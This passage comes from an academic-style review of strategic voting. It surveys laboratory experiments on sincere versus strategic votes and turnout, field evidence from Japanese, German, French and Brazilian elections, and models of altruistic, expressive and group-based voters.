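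The three treatments ranked in accuracy as predicted, but none of the differences was significant over all 20 rounds. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that such small differences may help explain why compulsory and voluntary voting coexist. The experiment is weak evidence for this because it used groups of nine, for which the theory already predicted similar accuracy. Participants in the compulsory treatment also paid nothing to vote, so the experiment does not show which system leaves voters better off.

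### When too many people turn out

In every voluntary session, subjects with B signals voted more often than subjects with A signals, as the theory predicts. Turnout was also lower for both groups when voting was costly. But turnout was higher than predicted in every case except the one where the prediction was 100 per cent. In the costly treatment, the estimated cutoff costs were 3.3 cents for an A signal and 8.4 cents for a B signal, compared with predictions of 2.7 and 5.5 cents. Turnout in this treatment moved towards the predictions as subjects gained experience, but was still above them in the last ten rounds.

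Excess turnout affects whether people should vote sincerely, because Krishna and Morgan's result depends on enough people with the weaker signal staying home. Too few did so in the free treatment, so some people with A signals should have voted insincerely, as Bhattacharya and colleagues point out.

Suppose the other eight turned out at the rates observed in the free treatment and voted sincerely. A person with an A signal would then lose 2.7 cents on average by voting for A instead of abstaining, and would gain about half a cent by voting for B. If we include the few insincere votes that subjects cast, a vote for A loses 2.0 cents and a vote for B loses 0.7, so abstaining was best, but anyone determined to vote should have voted against her signal.

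By the same calculation, subjects with an A signal voted too often in the costly treatment. At the observed rates, a vote for A was worth only about 0.6 of a cent to them, so they should have voted only when their bonus was zero, which happened one time in eleven. They voted 41 per cent of the time. A vote for B was worth about 6.2 cents to subjects with a B signal, so they should have voted 64 per cent of the time, fairly close to the actual 70.

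Bhattacharya and colleagues speculate that subjects disliked picking "no choice", even though the instructions avoided any reference to voting. But experiments on the swing voter's curse have not found a general reluctance to abstain. Marco Battaglini, Rebecca Morton and Thomas Palfrey (2010) studied voters who either knew the right answer or knew nothing, and the uninformed abstained, leaving the decision to the others. Morton and Jean-Robert Tyran (2011) gave everybody a signal but made it known who the experts were, and the non-experts sometimes abstained more than they should have. Subjects in both experiments knew whether they were poorly informed, whereas those in the jar experiment had to work out that a red ball was weaker evidence than a blue one, which may be why too few of them abstained.

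### Juries that must be unanimous

Many more people vote insincerely when a jury must be unanimous. In the first experiment on strategic voting in this kind of model, Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Palfrey (2000) found that between 30 and 50 per cent of subjects voted against their signals under unanimity. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe this as consistent with Feddersen and Pesendorfer's equilibrium for the experiment's conditions.

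A unanimity rule probably makes the strategic argument easier to see. A juror only has to notice that her vote to acquit changes the verdict when everyone else votes to convict. In the jar experiment, a voter has to work out that an even split of sincere votes is more likely with one jar than with the other.

Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) found that subjects who could not communicate voted strategically, roughly as theory predicts for each voting rule. When subjects could talk before voting, the voting rule made less difference and their decisions improved. These results fit the theoretical case for letting jurors deliberate.

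### Noisy best response

McKelvey and Palfrey proposed a way to allow for mistakes in 1995. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always, and everyone correctly expects the others to make such mistakes. In the usual version, if one of two options is worth *d* more than the other, a person chooses it with probability

1/(1 + e<sup>−*kd*</sup>).

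When *k* is zero, she chooses at random. As *k* grows, mistakes disappear and behaviour approaches an ordinary equilibrium. For the compulsory treatment of the jar experiment, Bhattacharya and colleagues estimate *k* at about 42 when *d* is in dollars. At that value, a subject would choose an option worth one cent more about 60 per cent of the time, and one worth ten cents more almost 99 per cent of the time.

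| Jar experiment | Observed | Ordinary equilibrium | Fitted quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere votes, A signal, compulsory | 89.6% | 84.4% | 79.7% |
| Turnout, A signal, free | 71.3% | 54.0% | 53.1% |
| Turnout, B signal, free | 94.4% | 100% | 87.7% |
| Turnout, A signal, costly | 40.8% | 27.0% | 36.1% |
| Turnout, B signal, costly | 69.9% | 55.0% | 55.4% |

Allowing for mistakes brings the prediction much closer to the data only for people with A signals in the costly treatment, and Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that it improves little on ordinary equilibrium here. It worsens the prediction of how often people vote sincerely under compulsory voting. A voter who makes random mistakes and is nearly indifferent between two votes should divide her votes more evenly. There should therefore have been more insincere votes than in the ordinary equilibrium, but there were fewer.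 Many subjects seem to have followed their own ball out of habit or preference, which random error does not explain.

### Turnout when voters disagree

With two alternatives and private values, voting insincerely isn't worthwhile even when too many people vote, so experiments on this case test only the decision to turn out. David Levine and Palfrey (2007) tested the model in which voters know their own costs but not those of others. The model predicted well how turnout varied across kinds of election. In the larger electorates, however, more people voted than it predicted, and the excess grew with the size of the electorate. Levine and Palfrey explain this by quantal response. In a larger electorate a vote is less likely to matter, so more people should abstain, but those with low costs lose little by voting mistakenly. Random errors therefore raise turnout when it should be close to zero.

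For *Costly voting: a large-scale real effort experiment*, Faravelli, Kalayci and Pimienta (2020) recruited 1,200 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They set up electorates of 30 and 300, with support either evenly split or clearly favoring one side. As predicted, people with higher voting costs voted less. A larger electorate reduced turnout when one side had a clear majority, and turnout in the large electorates was higher when support was evenly split.

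But in the large election with a clear majority, the majority turned out at a higher rate than the minority, the reverse of the underdog effect. Faravelli and colleagues can explain this by assuming that people get a little extra satisfaction from voting when their own side wins. This satisfaction would not make anyone vote for the other side. If people instead enjoyed having voted for the winner, whichever side it was, some might vote insincerely.

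Blais, Pilet and colleagues (2014), in *To vote or to abstain?*, are much more critical of the theory. In their main experiment, in Brussels and Montreal, groups of 21 people chose between two parties, and the instructions described the choice as an election. Each person had a position from 0 to 20 and earned more the closer the resulting policy was to it. The parties stood at 5 and 15, and voting cost one point, worth ten cents. Under plurality rule, turnout should have been at least 85 per cent in the more plausible equilibria, but it was 72 per cent. Under a proportional rule that averaged the parties' positions by vote share, turnout should have been below 30 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

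In the plurality elections, 71 per cent of the people who could not have gained by voting, given what the others did, voted anyway. This is weaker evidence of error than it seems, because people had to decide without knowing what the others would do. Votes were pivotal about a fifth of the time. For the twelve people in each group with the most at stake, a pivotal vote gained five points and voting cost one, so voting was roughly a fair bet.

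Two other results are harder to reconcile with the theory. Blais and colleagues asked half of the groups to forecast how the others would vote. Turnout was 72 per cent among people whose forecasts implied that voting would gain them money and 76 per cent among those whose forecasts implied a loss. Under the proportional rule, voting lost every participant money in every election, typically about seven cents, yet more than two thirds voted. Calling the task an election may have led participants to think of voting as a duty, as the experimenters intended. In a later version in Paris, where people kept the same position for ten elections, turnout under plurality rule fell from 65 per cent in the first three to 49 per cent in the last three. Some of the excess turnout therefore seems to disappear with repetition, at least under that rule.

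### Strategic votes with three candidates

With three candidates, sincere voting may not be a best response even when voters know what they want. Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, studied this with 288 students in Amsterdam, split into 24 electorates of twelve, each of which held 40 elections. Everyone had to vote. In each election, the computer gave every subject one of three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. A subject earned ten points if her first choice won and one point if her last choice won. Her second choice earned her three points in some electorates and eight in others, which correspond to a λ of 0.22 and 0.78. In half of the electorates, subjects learned before voting how many people had each ranking.

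Tyszler and Schram estimated the quantal response model from a pilot experiment in São Paulo, so its predictions did not depend on the Amsterdam data.

| Strategic votes | Observed | Ordinary equilibrium | Quantal response |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.22, rankings unknown | 5% | 0% | 6% |
| λ = 0.78, rankings unknown | 19% | 0% | 31% |
| λ = 0.22, rankings known | 17% | 24% | 16% |
| λ = 0.78, rankings known | 25% | 22% | 31% |

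When subjects did not know the rankings, each pair of candidates was equally likely to be in a close race. Voting for someone other than one's first choice was therefore a mistake whatever the value of λ, but it reduced a voter's expected payoff much less when λ was 0.78. Subjects made this mistake about four times as often at that value. This is good evidence for noisy best response, because in the ordinary equilibrium nobody votes strategically at either value.

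When subjects knew the rankings, strategic voting again increased with λ, although the ordinary equilibrium predicts a slight decrease. But at the higher value of λ, subjects were more sincere than the quantal response model predicts, with or without information. Subjects showed the same tendency in the compulsory jar treatment.

Information significantly increased strategic voting when λ was low, but not when it was high (p = 0.09). With information, supporters of the third-placed candidate voted strategically more often than sincerely, while supporters of the leading candidate almost never voted strategically. The leader won more than 93 per cent of these elections.

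Subjects voted strategically more often when their second choice was leading (44 per cent) than when their last choice was leading (29 per cent). The quantal response model, with λ at 0.22, predicts the opposite. Suppose that five people rank the candidates A, B, C, four rank them B, C, A, and three rank them C, A, B, so that A leads if everyone votes sincerely. The three can vote for A, their second choice, to stop B. The four can vote for C to stop A, because together with C's supporters they have seven votes. A voter may find it easier to switch to a candidate who is already ahead than to count on another group staying loyal to one who is behind.

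In *Multicandidate elections*, Bouton, Castanheira and Llorente-Saguer (2017) tested the effect of aggregate uncertainty, meaning that voters do not know how preferences are distributed in the electorate as a whole. In their plurality elections, most people voted sincerely when there was aggregate uncertainty. Without it, voters united in large numbers behind one candidate, who almost always won. Bouton and colleagues interpret the first result as support for theories in which more than two candidates can keep their votes, contrary to Duverger's law. The result also fits Myatt's explanation that many voters stay with a trailing candidate because they do not all know who is trailing.

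Even voters who know who is ahead may find it hard to decide how to vote if they have different information about which candidate is better. Bouton and Castanheira describe an experiment in which a majority faces this problem under plurality rule. If its members vote on their own information, they divide their votes and may let the minority win. If they all vote for one candidate, they reduce that risk but cannot use their information. Both outcomes occurred in the laboratory, and the size of the minority affected which one prevailed. Approval voting did far better than plurality rule because some subjects voted for both majority candidates, so they did not have to choose between using their information and beating the minority.

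### Turnout and party choice together

Few experiments let people choose both whether to vote and which of several parties to support. *A Simultaneous Analysis of Turnout and Voting under Proportional Representation* (Kamm and Schram, 2013) reports one that does. In its model, parties may have to form a coalition, and voters care about the policy the coalition adopts. A voter with extreme views may then have a reason to support a more moderate party, unlike in simpler proportional models where every vote moves policy directly.

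Kamm and Schram predict that voluntary voting weakens the reason to vote strategically for a moderate party. People with extreme views are the most likely to turn out because they have the most to lose if the opposite extreme wins. The election then becomes more of a contest between the extreme parties, and a strategic vote for a moderate party achieves less. Their experiment supported the prediction that people who vote are more likely to choose an extreme party when they could have abstained. It also supported the predictions that turnout is higher among supporters of extreme parties and when the parties are further apart.

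As in Krishna and Morgan's model, the option to abstain makes those who vote more sincere, but in Kamm and Schram's experiment this happens because abstention by moderates changes which parties are in contention. Kamm and Schram derived their predictions from quantal response equilibria, so the results also show that a model in which voters make mistakes can predict how the decision to vote interacts with the choice of party.

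People may not handle such calculations well. According to Kamm and Schram, an earlier experiment on coalitions by McCuen and Morton (2010) found strategic voting, but much less than theory predicted. Some subjects also deserted their favourite party when they should have stayed with it. McCuen and Morton suspected that their American subjects were not used to proportional representation.

### Small groups and small stakes

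People often miss a better choice, even in small groups. *Nash without Numbers* (2026) analyses an online task in which groups of four talk and then elect a leader, whose quiz score determines everyone's pay. Each member says how willing she is to lead and ranks the other three, and the two most willing members go to a runoff. In 70 per cent of the elections, at least one person could have got a result she preferred by acting differently.

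This test is demanding because a group of four fails if even one person misses a better choice. If each person were equally and independently likely to miss one, an individual rate of only 26 per cent would produce the same figure. The better choice could also be to show less willingness to lead and so drop out of the runoff, which is unrelated to voting sincerely.

Experiments with small groups cannot show how people behave when a vote is almost certain not to matter. In the compulsory jar treatment, the other eight votes split evenly, making the remaining vote decisive, about 4 per cent of the time with one jar and 21 per cent with the other. With a million voters, the chance of an even split could be too small to estimate. Many of the theoretical results also concern very large electorates. Duverger's law, for example, relies on one kind of close race becoming far more likely than the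 others, which may not happen among twelve people. Even the electorates of 300 were small, and those experiments tested turnout with only two sides.

The stakes are small too. Always following an A signal in the compulsory jar treatment cost a subject about 50 cents over the session, compared with average earnings of more than $22. Someone who mildly disliked voting against her own evidence, or who did not want to do the arithmetic, had little reason to stop. Larger payments might produce more strategic voting, but real elections would not necessarily do so, because the outcome matters much more but a single vote is much less likely to affect it. Laboratory subjects also have more opportunity to learn, since they see the result and vote again within minutes, up to 40 times in a session, while most citizens wait years between elections.

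## Strategic voting measured in real elections

Outside the laboratory, researchers cannot set voters' preferences, so they cannot tell from a vote alone whether it is sincere or strategic. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, cites a proof by Arianna Degan and Antonio Merlo that, for any votes cast in a single election, some set of preferences would make them all sincere. To find strategic votes, researchers need separate evidence about preferences, or a comparison in which something other than preferences changes.

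Counting the votes that people cast against their preferences also misses most of the voters who would be willing to do so. Suppose 70 per cent of voters would desert a favourite who could not win, but only 10 per cent have such a favourite. About 7 per cent of voters then desert, and the other strategic voters vote sincerely because their favourites have a chance. In *Inferring Strategic Voting*, Kawai and Watanabe (2013) call a vote for anyone but the voter's favourite misaligned, and they call a voter strategic if she considers when her vote could be pivotal, whether or not she then deserts her favourite. They argue that earlier studies reported the share of misaligned votes as if it were the share of strategic voters.

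### What voters tell surveys

The simplest way to look for misaligned votes is to ask people whom they preferred and whom they voted for. Pons and Tricaud's 2017 draft of *Expressive Voting and Its Cost* reviews estimates ranging from 3 per cent (André Blais and colleagues, 2001) to 17 per cent (Richard Niemi and colleagues, 1992). *Strategic Votes and Sincere Counterfactuals* (2017) infers from a post-election survey in Spain how strategic voters would have voted if they had been sincere, and estimates that about 2.2 per cent of voters were strategic in this sense.

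Survey answers can overstate or understate strategic voting. Some people falsely claim to have voted for the winner, and if they name someone else as their favourite, they look strategic. Others name whoever they voted for as their favourite even if they preferred someone else, which hides a strategic vote. Spenkuch cites a finding by Michael Alvarez and Jonathan Nagler that estimates can differ by a factor of seven depending on survey design.

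Even an accurate count of misaligned votes would include some that were not strategic. For example, a voter may support one party but vote for another party's local candidate because they admire that candidate. Meffert and colleagues (2011) found that the theory of strategic voting explained the choices of only a small number of voters, and that most insincere votes had other causes. Surveys can therefore overstate how many people voted strategically, even if they also understate how many were willing to.

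### Japan: similar towns in different districts

Kawai and Watanabe estimated preferences from election results instead. They used Japan's 2005 general election, in which 300 single-seat districts each elected a member of the House of Representatives by plurality rule. Their 2010 draft analyses 175 of these districts, 158 with three candidates and the rest with four. Results are available for each municipality, and a district has about nine on average.

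Two hypothetical left-leaning towns illustrate the method. Their residents have similar ages, incomes and education, but one town is in a left-leaning district and the other is in a conservative district where the left-wing candidate has no chance. If everyone votes sincerely, the towns should vote similarly, after allowing for differences between the candidates. If the town in the conservative district gives many more votes to a centrist, some of its voters are probably voting strategically.

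Kawai and Watanabe's published estimate is that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic, but only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent cast misaligned votes. These are ranges because nobody knows which close races voters thought likely. They assume only that everyone in a district had the same beliefs, and that voters thought a candidate with more votes was at least as likely to be in a close race as one with fewer.

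The second figure is much lower, as one would expect when most voters prefer a candidate who is already in contention. In the districts studied, candidates of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and the Democratic Party averaged 50 and 38 per cent of the vote, while those of the Japanese Communist Party averaged less than 8 per cent.

The first figure depends more on the model. If left-leaning people in conservative districts hold more moderate views for reasons other than age, income and education, sincere voters could produce the same pattern as strategic ones.

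The draft also estimates that if everyone had voted sincerely, the LDP would have lost between 20 and 45 of the 131 seats it won, out of 175, and the Democratic Party would have gained between 17 and 40. Kawai and Watanabe explain that a few misaligned votes can change many seats when margins are small. But the direction of the change is puzzling. Former LDP politicians ran as a group in 22 of the districts and won nine, so the LDP won at most 13 of those. At least seven of the seats it would have lost must therefore have been in districts with only an LDP candidate, a Democrat and a Communist.

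The draft places the Communists close to the Democrats in ideology. Communists who voted strategically should mostly have helped the Democrats, so sincere voting should have reduced the Democrats' vote in these districts. Sincere voting could have won the Democrats seats only if many of their own supporters had deserted a Democratic candidate in second place. That would be sensible only if those supporters thought a close race between the LDP and the Communists was fairly likely. The model allows this belief, but it is implausible, so the seat estimates deserve less weight than the finding that misaligned votes were rare.

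The model leaves out abstention, so it cannot be used to test whether the cost of voting kept supporters of weak candidates at home. Kawai and Watanabe explain that including turnout is possible but would require much more computation. The choice between candidates depends only on the relative sizes of the pivot probabilities, whereas turnout depends on their absolute sizes. A vote becomes ten times as valuable when its pivot probability rises from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10 billion, so the computation would have to distinguish extremely small probabilities.

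### Germany: two votes on one ballot

German voters provide more direct evidence of their preferences because each casts two votes at the same time. The list vote is for a party, and parties that get at least 5 per cent of these votes receive seats in the national parliament roughly in proportion to them. The candidate vote helps choose a local representative by plurality rule in one of 299 districts. A supporter of a small party can therefore help it win seats with the list vote even if its local candidate has no chance of winning.

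Spenkuch compared list and candidate votes by precinct in the 2005 and 2009 elections. In 2009 there were almost 89,000 precincts, each with a few hundred voters. When a party's share of the list vote is ten percentage points higher in one precinct than in another in the same district, its candidate's share of the candidate vote is also about ten points higher if she is a serious contender, but only about 6 to 6.5 points higher if she has no chance of winning. The same candidate stands in both precincts, so her general popularity does not explain the difference. Spenkuch concludes that about 35 per cent of voters desert their favourite candidate when she cannot win.

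Voters seem to abandon hopeless candidates for strategic reasons. They were about three times as likely to do so when an allied party's candidate was in contention as when they had to choose between two opponents. In 2009, 83 per cent of Free Democrats who gave their candidate vote to another party chose a candidate from the Christian Democrats, their party's coalition partner. Spenkuch estimates that about one district in ten would have had a different winner without strategic voting, though many of these changes cancel out in the national totals.

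A list vote does not always reveal a voter's favourite party. A Christian Democrat might give her list vote to the Free Democrats to strengthen the two parties' coalition, and vote sincerely for the local Christian Democratic candidate. In the data, she would look like a Free Democrat who had deserted a hopeless candidate. Spenkuch defines a voter's preferred party as the one she would like to win the next seat in parliament, so her list vote still counts as sincere. On this definition, however, people who "desert" their preferred party's candidate may be voting for the party they have always supported.

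The design also provides little evidence about the cost of voting. A Free Democrat who comes to the polls to cast her list vote saves almost no effort by leaving the candidate vote blank, so her position is close to that of a voter under compulsory voting. Arzumanyan and Polborn's argument that a cost keeps strategic voters at home does not apply to her. If she cares only about the result and prefers one of the contenders to the other, she should vote for that contender over a favourite with no real chance of winning. The main estimate implies that about two thirds of voters in this position do not.

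Spenkuch's 35 per cent is well below Kawai and Watanabe's range, partly because the two studies define a strategic voter differently. In the German analysis, anyone who stays with a hopeless candidate is sincere, whereas a strategic voter in the Japanese model may stay with a trailing candidate if she thinks that candidate might be in a close race. The same behaviour could therefore produce a higher share of strategic voters in the Japanese study.

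Dividing voters into two fixed types may also be wrong. If 35 per cent of people were always strategic and the rest always sincere, desertion should not depend so much on whether an ally was in contention, unless many voters saw no difference between two opponents. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, a later study of Germany, Spenkuch (2018) tested the pivotal-voter model against the theory that people gain satisfaction from supporting their favourite. Neither could explain the main features of the data, and voters did not fall neatly into sincere and strategic types.

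Germany's electoral rules provide another test, because extra votes could make a party lose a seat. In each state, a party received either as many seats as the districts it had won or its proportional share, whichever was larger. If it had already won more districts than its share, extra list votes there could move one of its proportional seats to that state from another, leaving the party with one seat fewer overall. *Please Don't Vote for Me* (Spenkuch 2012) studied a 2005 by-election in which a party could gain a seat by receiving fewer votes. Voters' response implied that at least 9 per cent of them were strategic. This estimate does not require any assumption about how voters judge which candidates can win.

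### France: the same race with and without a third candidate

Pons and Tricaud (2018), in *Expressive Voting and Its Cost*, avoid measuring preferences by studying what happens when a third candidate joins a race. In French parliamentary and local elections, if nobody wins outright in the first round, the top two candidates go on to a second. A third candidate may join them if she received votes from at least 12.5 per cent of registered citizens. Districts where the third candidate finished just above or just below this threshold should otherwise be similar, so differences in their second-round results show the effect of having a third candidate.

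The 2017 draft covers 7,257 races in parliamentary elections from 1978 to 2012 and local elections in 2011 and 2015. Only about 55 per cent of third candidates who barely qualified stayed in the race, and the estimates account for this. *Expressive voting and its costs* (Pons, Tricaud and McIntyre, 2019) summarises the final results.

| Effect of a third candidate in the second round | Change, as a percentage of registered citizens |
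|---|---|
| Turnout | +4.0 |
| Blank and spoiled ballots | −3.7 |
| Votes for any candidate | +7.8 |
| Votes for the first two candidates | −6.9 |

Nearly 15 per cent of registered citizens vote for the third candidate. Slightly more than half of this support corresponds to a rise in the total vote for all candidates, and the rest to votes that the first two lose. These are net changes, so they do not show exactly how many people changed their behaviour. The draft estimates that between 27 and 55 per cent of the third candidate's voters would not have voted for either of the others. Pons and Tricaud call these people "loyal" voters and the rest "switchers".

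The switchers often help elect the candidate they like least. The draft examines races in which the third candidate stood to the left or right of both leaders and was unlikely to finish in the top two. In 19.2 per cent of these races, her presence caused the leader closer to her to lose. For example, a far-right candidate might take enough votes from a mainstream conservative for the left to win. Third candidates often withdraw under party agreements in favour of someone from the same side, but those from a different political camp usually stay in the race.

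In France, adding a third candidate changed many people's behaviour, whereas in Xefteris's equilibria for costly voting, adding hopeless candidates to a race between two contenders changes nobody's. The French third candidates did not always trail far behind, and on average they won about a quarter of the second-round vote. But the draft finds an equally strong effect on the leader closer to the third candidate in races where that candidate seemed very unlikely to finish in the top two.

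When the third candidate was absent, some voters behaved as the theories predict. The switchers voted for their second choice, as in Xefteris's equilibria, and some of the loyal voters stayed home, as Arzumanyan and Polborn would expect of people who care little which of the two contenders wins. But the drop in blank and spoiled ballots when that candidate ran suggests that nearly half of the additional votes came from people who would otherwise have gone to the polls and chosen neither contender. The cost of voting cannot explain why they would not choose, since they would have borne it anyway.

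Neither theory can explain why people vote for a candidate who they know will lose, unless voting for her has some value apart from its effect on the result. Pons and Tricaud conclude that many voters value expressing their preference, but some other motives could produce the same election results. Some voters may have misjudged the race, although they had seen the first-round result a week earlier. Others may have wanted to show that their party had enough support to compete next time, which is a strategic reason for a sincere vote.

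The French comparison also cannot measure the share of strategic voters. Someone who prefers the third candidate but votes for one of the leaders would vote the same way if the third candidate were absent, so that person does not affect the difference between the two kinds of race. The results do show that many people vote for their favourite even when that candidate is unlikely to win.

### Brazil: different rules in similar cities

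Brazil's rules for electing mayors allow a test of whether people vote more strategically when they have more reason to. Cities with more than 200,000 voters hold a runoff if nobody wins a majority in the first round. Smaller cities hold a single round, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Voters usually have more reason to desert a third-placed candidate in a single round, because they have no later chance to vote against the candidate they like least.

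In *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, Fujiwara (2011) compared cities just above and just below this threshold. In single-round elections, third-placed candidates lost votes to the top two, especially when the race was close. Differences in the number of candidates, their parties and their observable characteristics did not explain the result. Since the cities were otherwise similar, this is good evidence that voting rules cause the concentration of votes that Duverger described.

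Voters may not be solely responsible. Donors, party workers and candidates may also give up on a third-placed campaign sooner when there is only one round, and a voter who then sees less of that candidate might change her sincere preference. Voting is also compulsory for most Brazilian adults, so the result supports the classic models in which everybody votes, but does not show whether people who choose to vote despite its cost would also desert their favourite.

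A 2016 study of Italian elections by Massimo Bordignon and colleagues did not find the same difference between the two rules, as Bouton and Ogden point out. They suggest that the difference depends on how evenly the majority is divided, how large a threat the minority candidate poses and how strongly voters prefer one majority candidate to the other. It would therefore be hard to detect in a city where the leading candidate is far ahead.

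*Is there more strategic voting under plurality or majority runoff?* (2025) uses surveys to extend the comparison to presidential elections around the world. A runoff system is more expensive because it may need a second round, so how much strategic voting it prevents matters when countries choose between it and plurality. Surveys can cover many more countries than a study based on a population threshold within one country, but countries with different rules also differ in their parties and political history.

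### Texas: turnout and winning margins

None of these studies tests whether a pivotal-voter model can explain both who votes and the final result. Stephen Coate, Michael Conlin and Andrea Moro tested this in 2008 using local referendums on alcohol sales in Texas. The referendums suited the theory because they were small, so each vote was more likely to be pivotal than in a national election. They also had only two options, so voters had no reason to desert their favourite. Spenkuch reports that Coate and colleagues rejected the model because it could not reproduce the winning margins.

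The underdog effect makes margins a difficult test. In the earlier example, citizens favoured A by three to two but each side expected about 800 votes, so the typical margin would be only about 32 votes, or 2 per cent of the total. The effect is weaker when voting costs vary, but it still narrows the winner's lead. A comfortable victory therefore requires a much larger difference in support, or in how much the two sides care, than it would if both sides turned out at the same rate.

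A failure to predict margins is therefore evidence against the model's account of turnout, not evidence that people voted insincerely.

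## 2006 to 2026: voters moved by duty, groups or rough estimates

When voting is costly, self-interested voters who correctly judged their chance of changing the result would rarely vote in a large election. Theorists have tried to explain mass turnout by changing their assumptions about what voters care about, whom they act with or how they estimate that chance. With two candidates and known preferences, people who vote still do so sincerely under most of these changes, by the same dominance argument as before. With three candidates, or with voters who act together, whether they vote sincerely depends on the model.

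### Voters who care about everyone

A vote is worth more to someone who cares about the whole population. If her chance of being pivotal is proportional to 1/*n* and the benefit she counts is proportional to *n*, the value of her vote does not depend on the size of the electorate. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan used this argument in 2007, taking the pivot probability as given. In *Altruism and Voting* (2012), Evren derived that probability from the voters' behaviour.

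In Evren's model, some citizens are altruists and the rest stay home. Nobody knows what share of each candidate's supporters are altruists. Suppose that 60 per cent of a million citizens favour A and 40 per cent favour B, and that the share of altruists on each side is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. Each altruist believes her candidate's win would be worth $100 to every citizen, and she weighs other people's gains at 5 per cent of her own, so victory is worth about $5 million to her. Voting costs are spread evenly between $0 and $20.

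In equilibrium, an altruist's vote has about a 2.9 in a million chance of changing the winner if she favours B, and 2.3 in a million if she favours A. She therefore votes if it costs her less than about $14.30 in the first case or $11.70 in the second. Expected turnout is 32 per cent, and A wins about 59 per cent of the time. With ten million citizens, turnout would be the same, because the pivot probabilities would be a tenth as large and the benefit ten times as large. A selfish citizen would gain less than a twentieth of a cent by voting.

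This result depends on uncertainty about the electorate as a whole. If everyone knew that exactly half of each side were altruists, only about 1,500 of the million citizens would vote. Evren proves that when the shares of altruists are known and equal but one side is larger, turnout falls to zero as the electorate grows. If one side keeps any lead as the electorate grows, the pivot probability shrinks exponentially, while the benefit an altruist takes into account grows only in proportion to *n*.

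Taken literally, the altruist in the example would pay up to $5 million to decide the election herself. In Evren's more modest interpretation, the altruist thinks voting is the right thing to do when its expected benefit to society exceeds its cost, and she gets some satisfaction from doing right. She would then give up no more than that satisfaction is worth to her.

With two candidates, altruists who vote do so sincerely, but an altruist may prefer a candidate who would not do the most for her own income. For example, an economist might vote against a free-trade candidate out of concern for low-skilled workers, and her vote is sincere if she prefers the other candidate overall.

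With three candidates, an altruistic voter may still desert her favorite, because altruism multiplies all her stakes by the same factor, which cancels out of the desertion condition. But the higher stakes bring some strategic voters back to the polls. Suppose the pivot probability is 3 in a million for B and C and 0.3 in a million for each of the other pairs. An altruist values a win for A over C at $5 million and a win for B over C at half that. A vote for A is worth $2.25 to her and a vote for B $6.75, so she votes for B if her cost of voting is below $6.75. A selfish voter with the same ranking and a stake of $100 would gain about a hundredth of a cent from voting for B and stay home.

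The uncertainty that sustains turnout also limits how many voters desert a trailing candidate. In Palfrey's model, she loses nearly all her votes in a large election because one kind of close race becomes far more likely than the others. If the uncertainty instead makes the probability of every kind of close race fall in proportion to 1/*n*, the ratios between those probabilities approach constants. A voter's λ then still matters in a large election, and some of the trailing candidate's supporters still vote for her.

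### Voting to express support

People may also vote because they like to support a candidate, much as fans cheer for a team without expecting to affect the score. Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky set out this theory of expressive voting in 1993. If a voter wants to express support for her favourite, she votes sincerely whatever the others do, so there is no need to work out an equilibrium. The cost of voting affects only whether she votes.

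This theory fits the behaviour of some voters well, such as the many Indians who go to the polls and choose "none of the above". But purely expressive voters would not desert a favourite because she was trailing, and real voters sometimes do. *Political Competition and Strategic Voting in Multi-Candidate Elections* (Bernhardt, Krasa and Squintani, 2024) cites a 2018 study of voting intentions by Paul Abramson and colleagues. Among people with the least strategic reason to vote for their second choice, 1.4 per cent planned to do so, compared with 27.1 per cent of those with the strongest reason. Purely expressive voting cannot easily explain this difference.

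Bernhardt and colleagues therefore give voters both motives. But if each voter acts alone, even a slight wish to express support outweighs a tiny chance of changing the result. Suppose a voter puts 1 per cent weight on supporting the candidate she likes and 99 per cent on who wins, and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding a race between her second and last choices. She should abandon her favourite only if the difference between those two matters to her about 10,000 times as much as the difference between her first and second choices. If mixed motives are common, most strategic voting in large elections must come from people who overestimate their influence or see themselves as acting with others.

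### Ethical voters and groups

In 2006, Timothy Feddersen and Alvaro Sandroni proposed a model of voters who act with others. An ethical voter in this model asks which rule people like her should follow, given what the other side does, and gets satisfaction from doing her part. With two candidates, the rule is to vote for the candidate she prefers if her cost of voting is below a cutoff. As in Evren's model, nobody knows how many supporters of each side are ethical. Evren shows that when voters on the same side are similar enough, the two models make the same predictions about large elections, apart from how they measure the election's importance.

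Bouton and Ogden apply this approach to three candidates. A's supporters and B's supporters together form a majority, and both rank C last. Each group chooses how its members will vote so as to maximise the group's welfare. The share of each group that turns out is random and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. This could happen if an unknown share of people felt a duty to vote that outweighed the cost of voting. The cost would then affect who votes but not which candidate they choose.

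Suppose that A and B each have the support of 30 per cent of citizens and C has 40 per cent. If everyone votes sincerely, A and B each win 25 per cent of the time and C wins the other half. If the majority unites behind B, B wins 71 per cent of the time. By switching to B, A's supporters would lose a 25 per cent chance of electing A rather than B, but the chance of keeping C out would rise by 21 percentage points. They should vote sincerely if

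0.25(1 − λ) ≥ 0.21λ,

which means that λ is at most about 0.54.

The next table also shows a less even split and the effect of a runoff between the top two candidates. As Bouton and Ogden assume, turnout is drawn again for the second round, and C's supporters abstain if C is eliminated.

| Support for A, B and C | Rule | Sincere voting | Majority unites behind B | Majority unites behind A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
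| 30%, 30%, 40% | Plurality | λ up to 0.54 | λ from 0.54 | λ from 0.54 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | Runoff | λ up to 0.76 | λ from 0.76 | λ from 0.76 |
| 24%, 36%, 40% | Plurality | λ up to 0.41 | λ from 0.41 | λ from 0.66 |
| 24%, 36%, 40% | Runoff | λ up to 0.64 | λ from 0.64 | λ from 0.82 |

Sincere voting is easier to sustain as an equilibrium when the majority is evenly divided, because each half then has a reasonable chance of electing its favourite, and when C has less support. If C had 45 per cent and A and B were still equal, the limit under plurality rule would fall from 0.54 to 0.51. A runoff gives the majority a second chance to stop C. Bouton and Ogden prove that whenever sincere voting is an equilibrium under plurality rule, it is also one in the first round of a runoff. The French system, which can let a third candidate into the second round, falls between plurality rule and an ordinary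 runoff.

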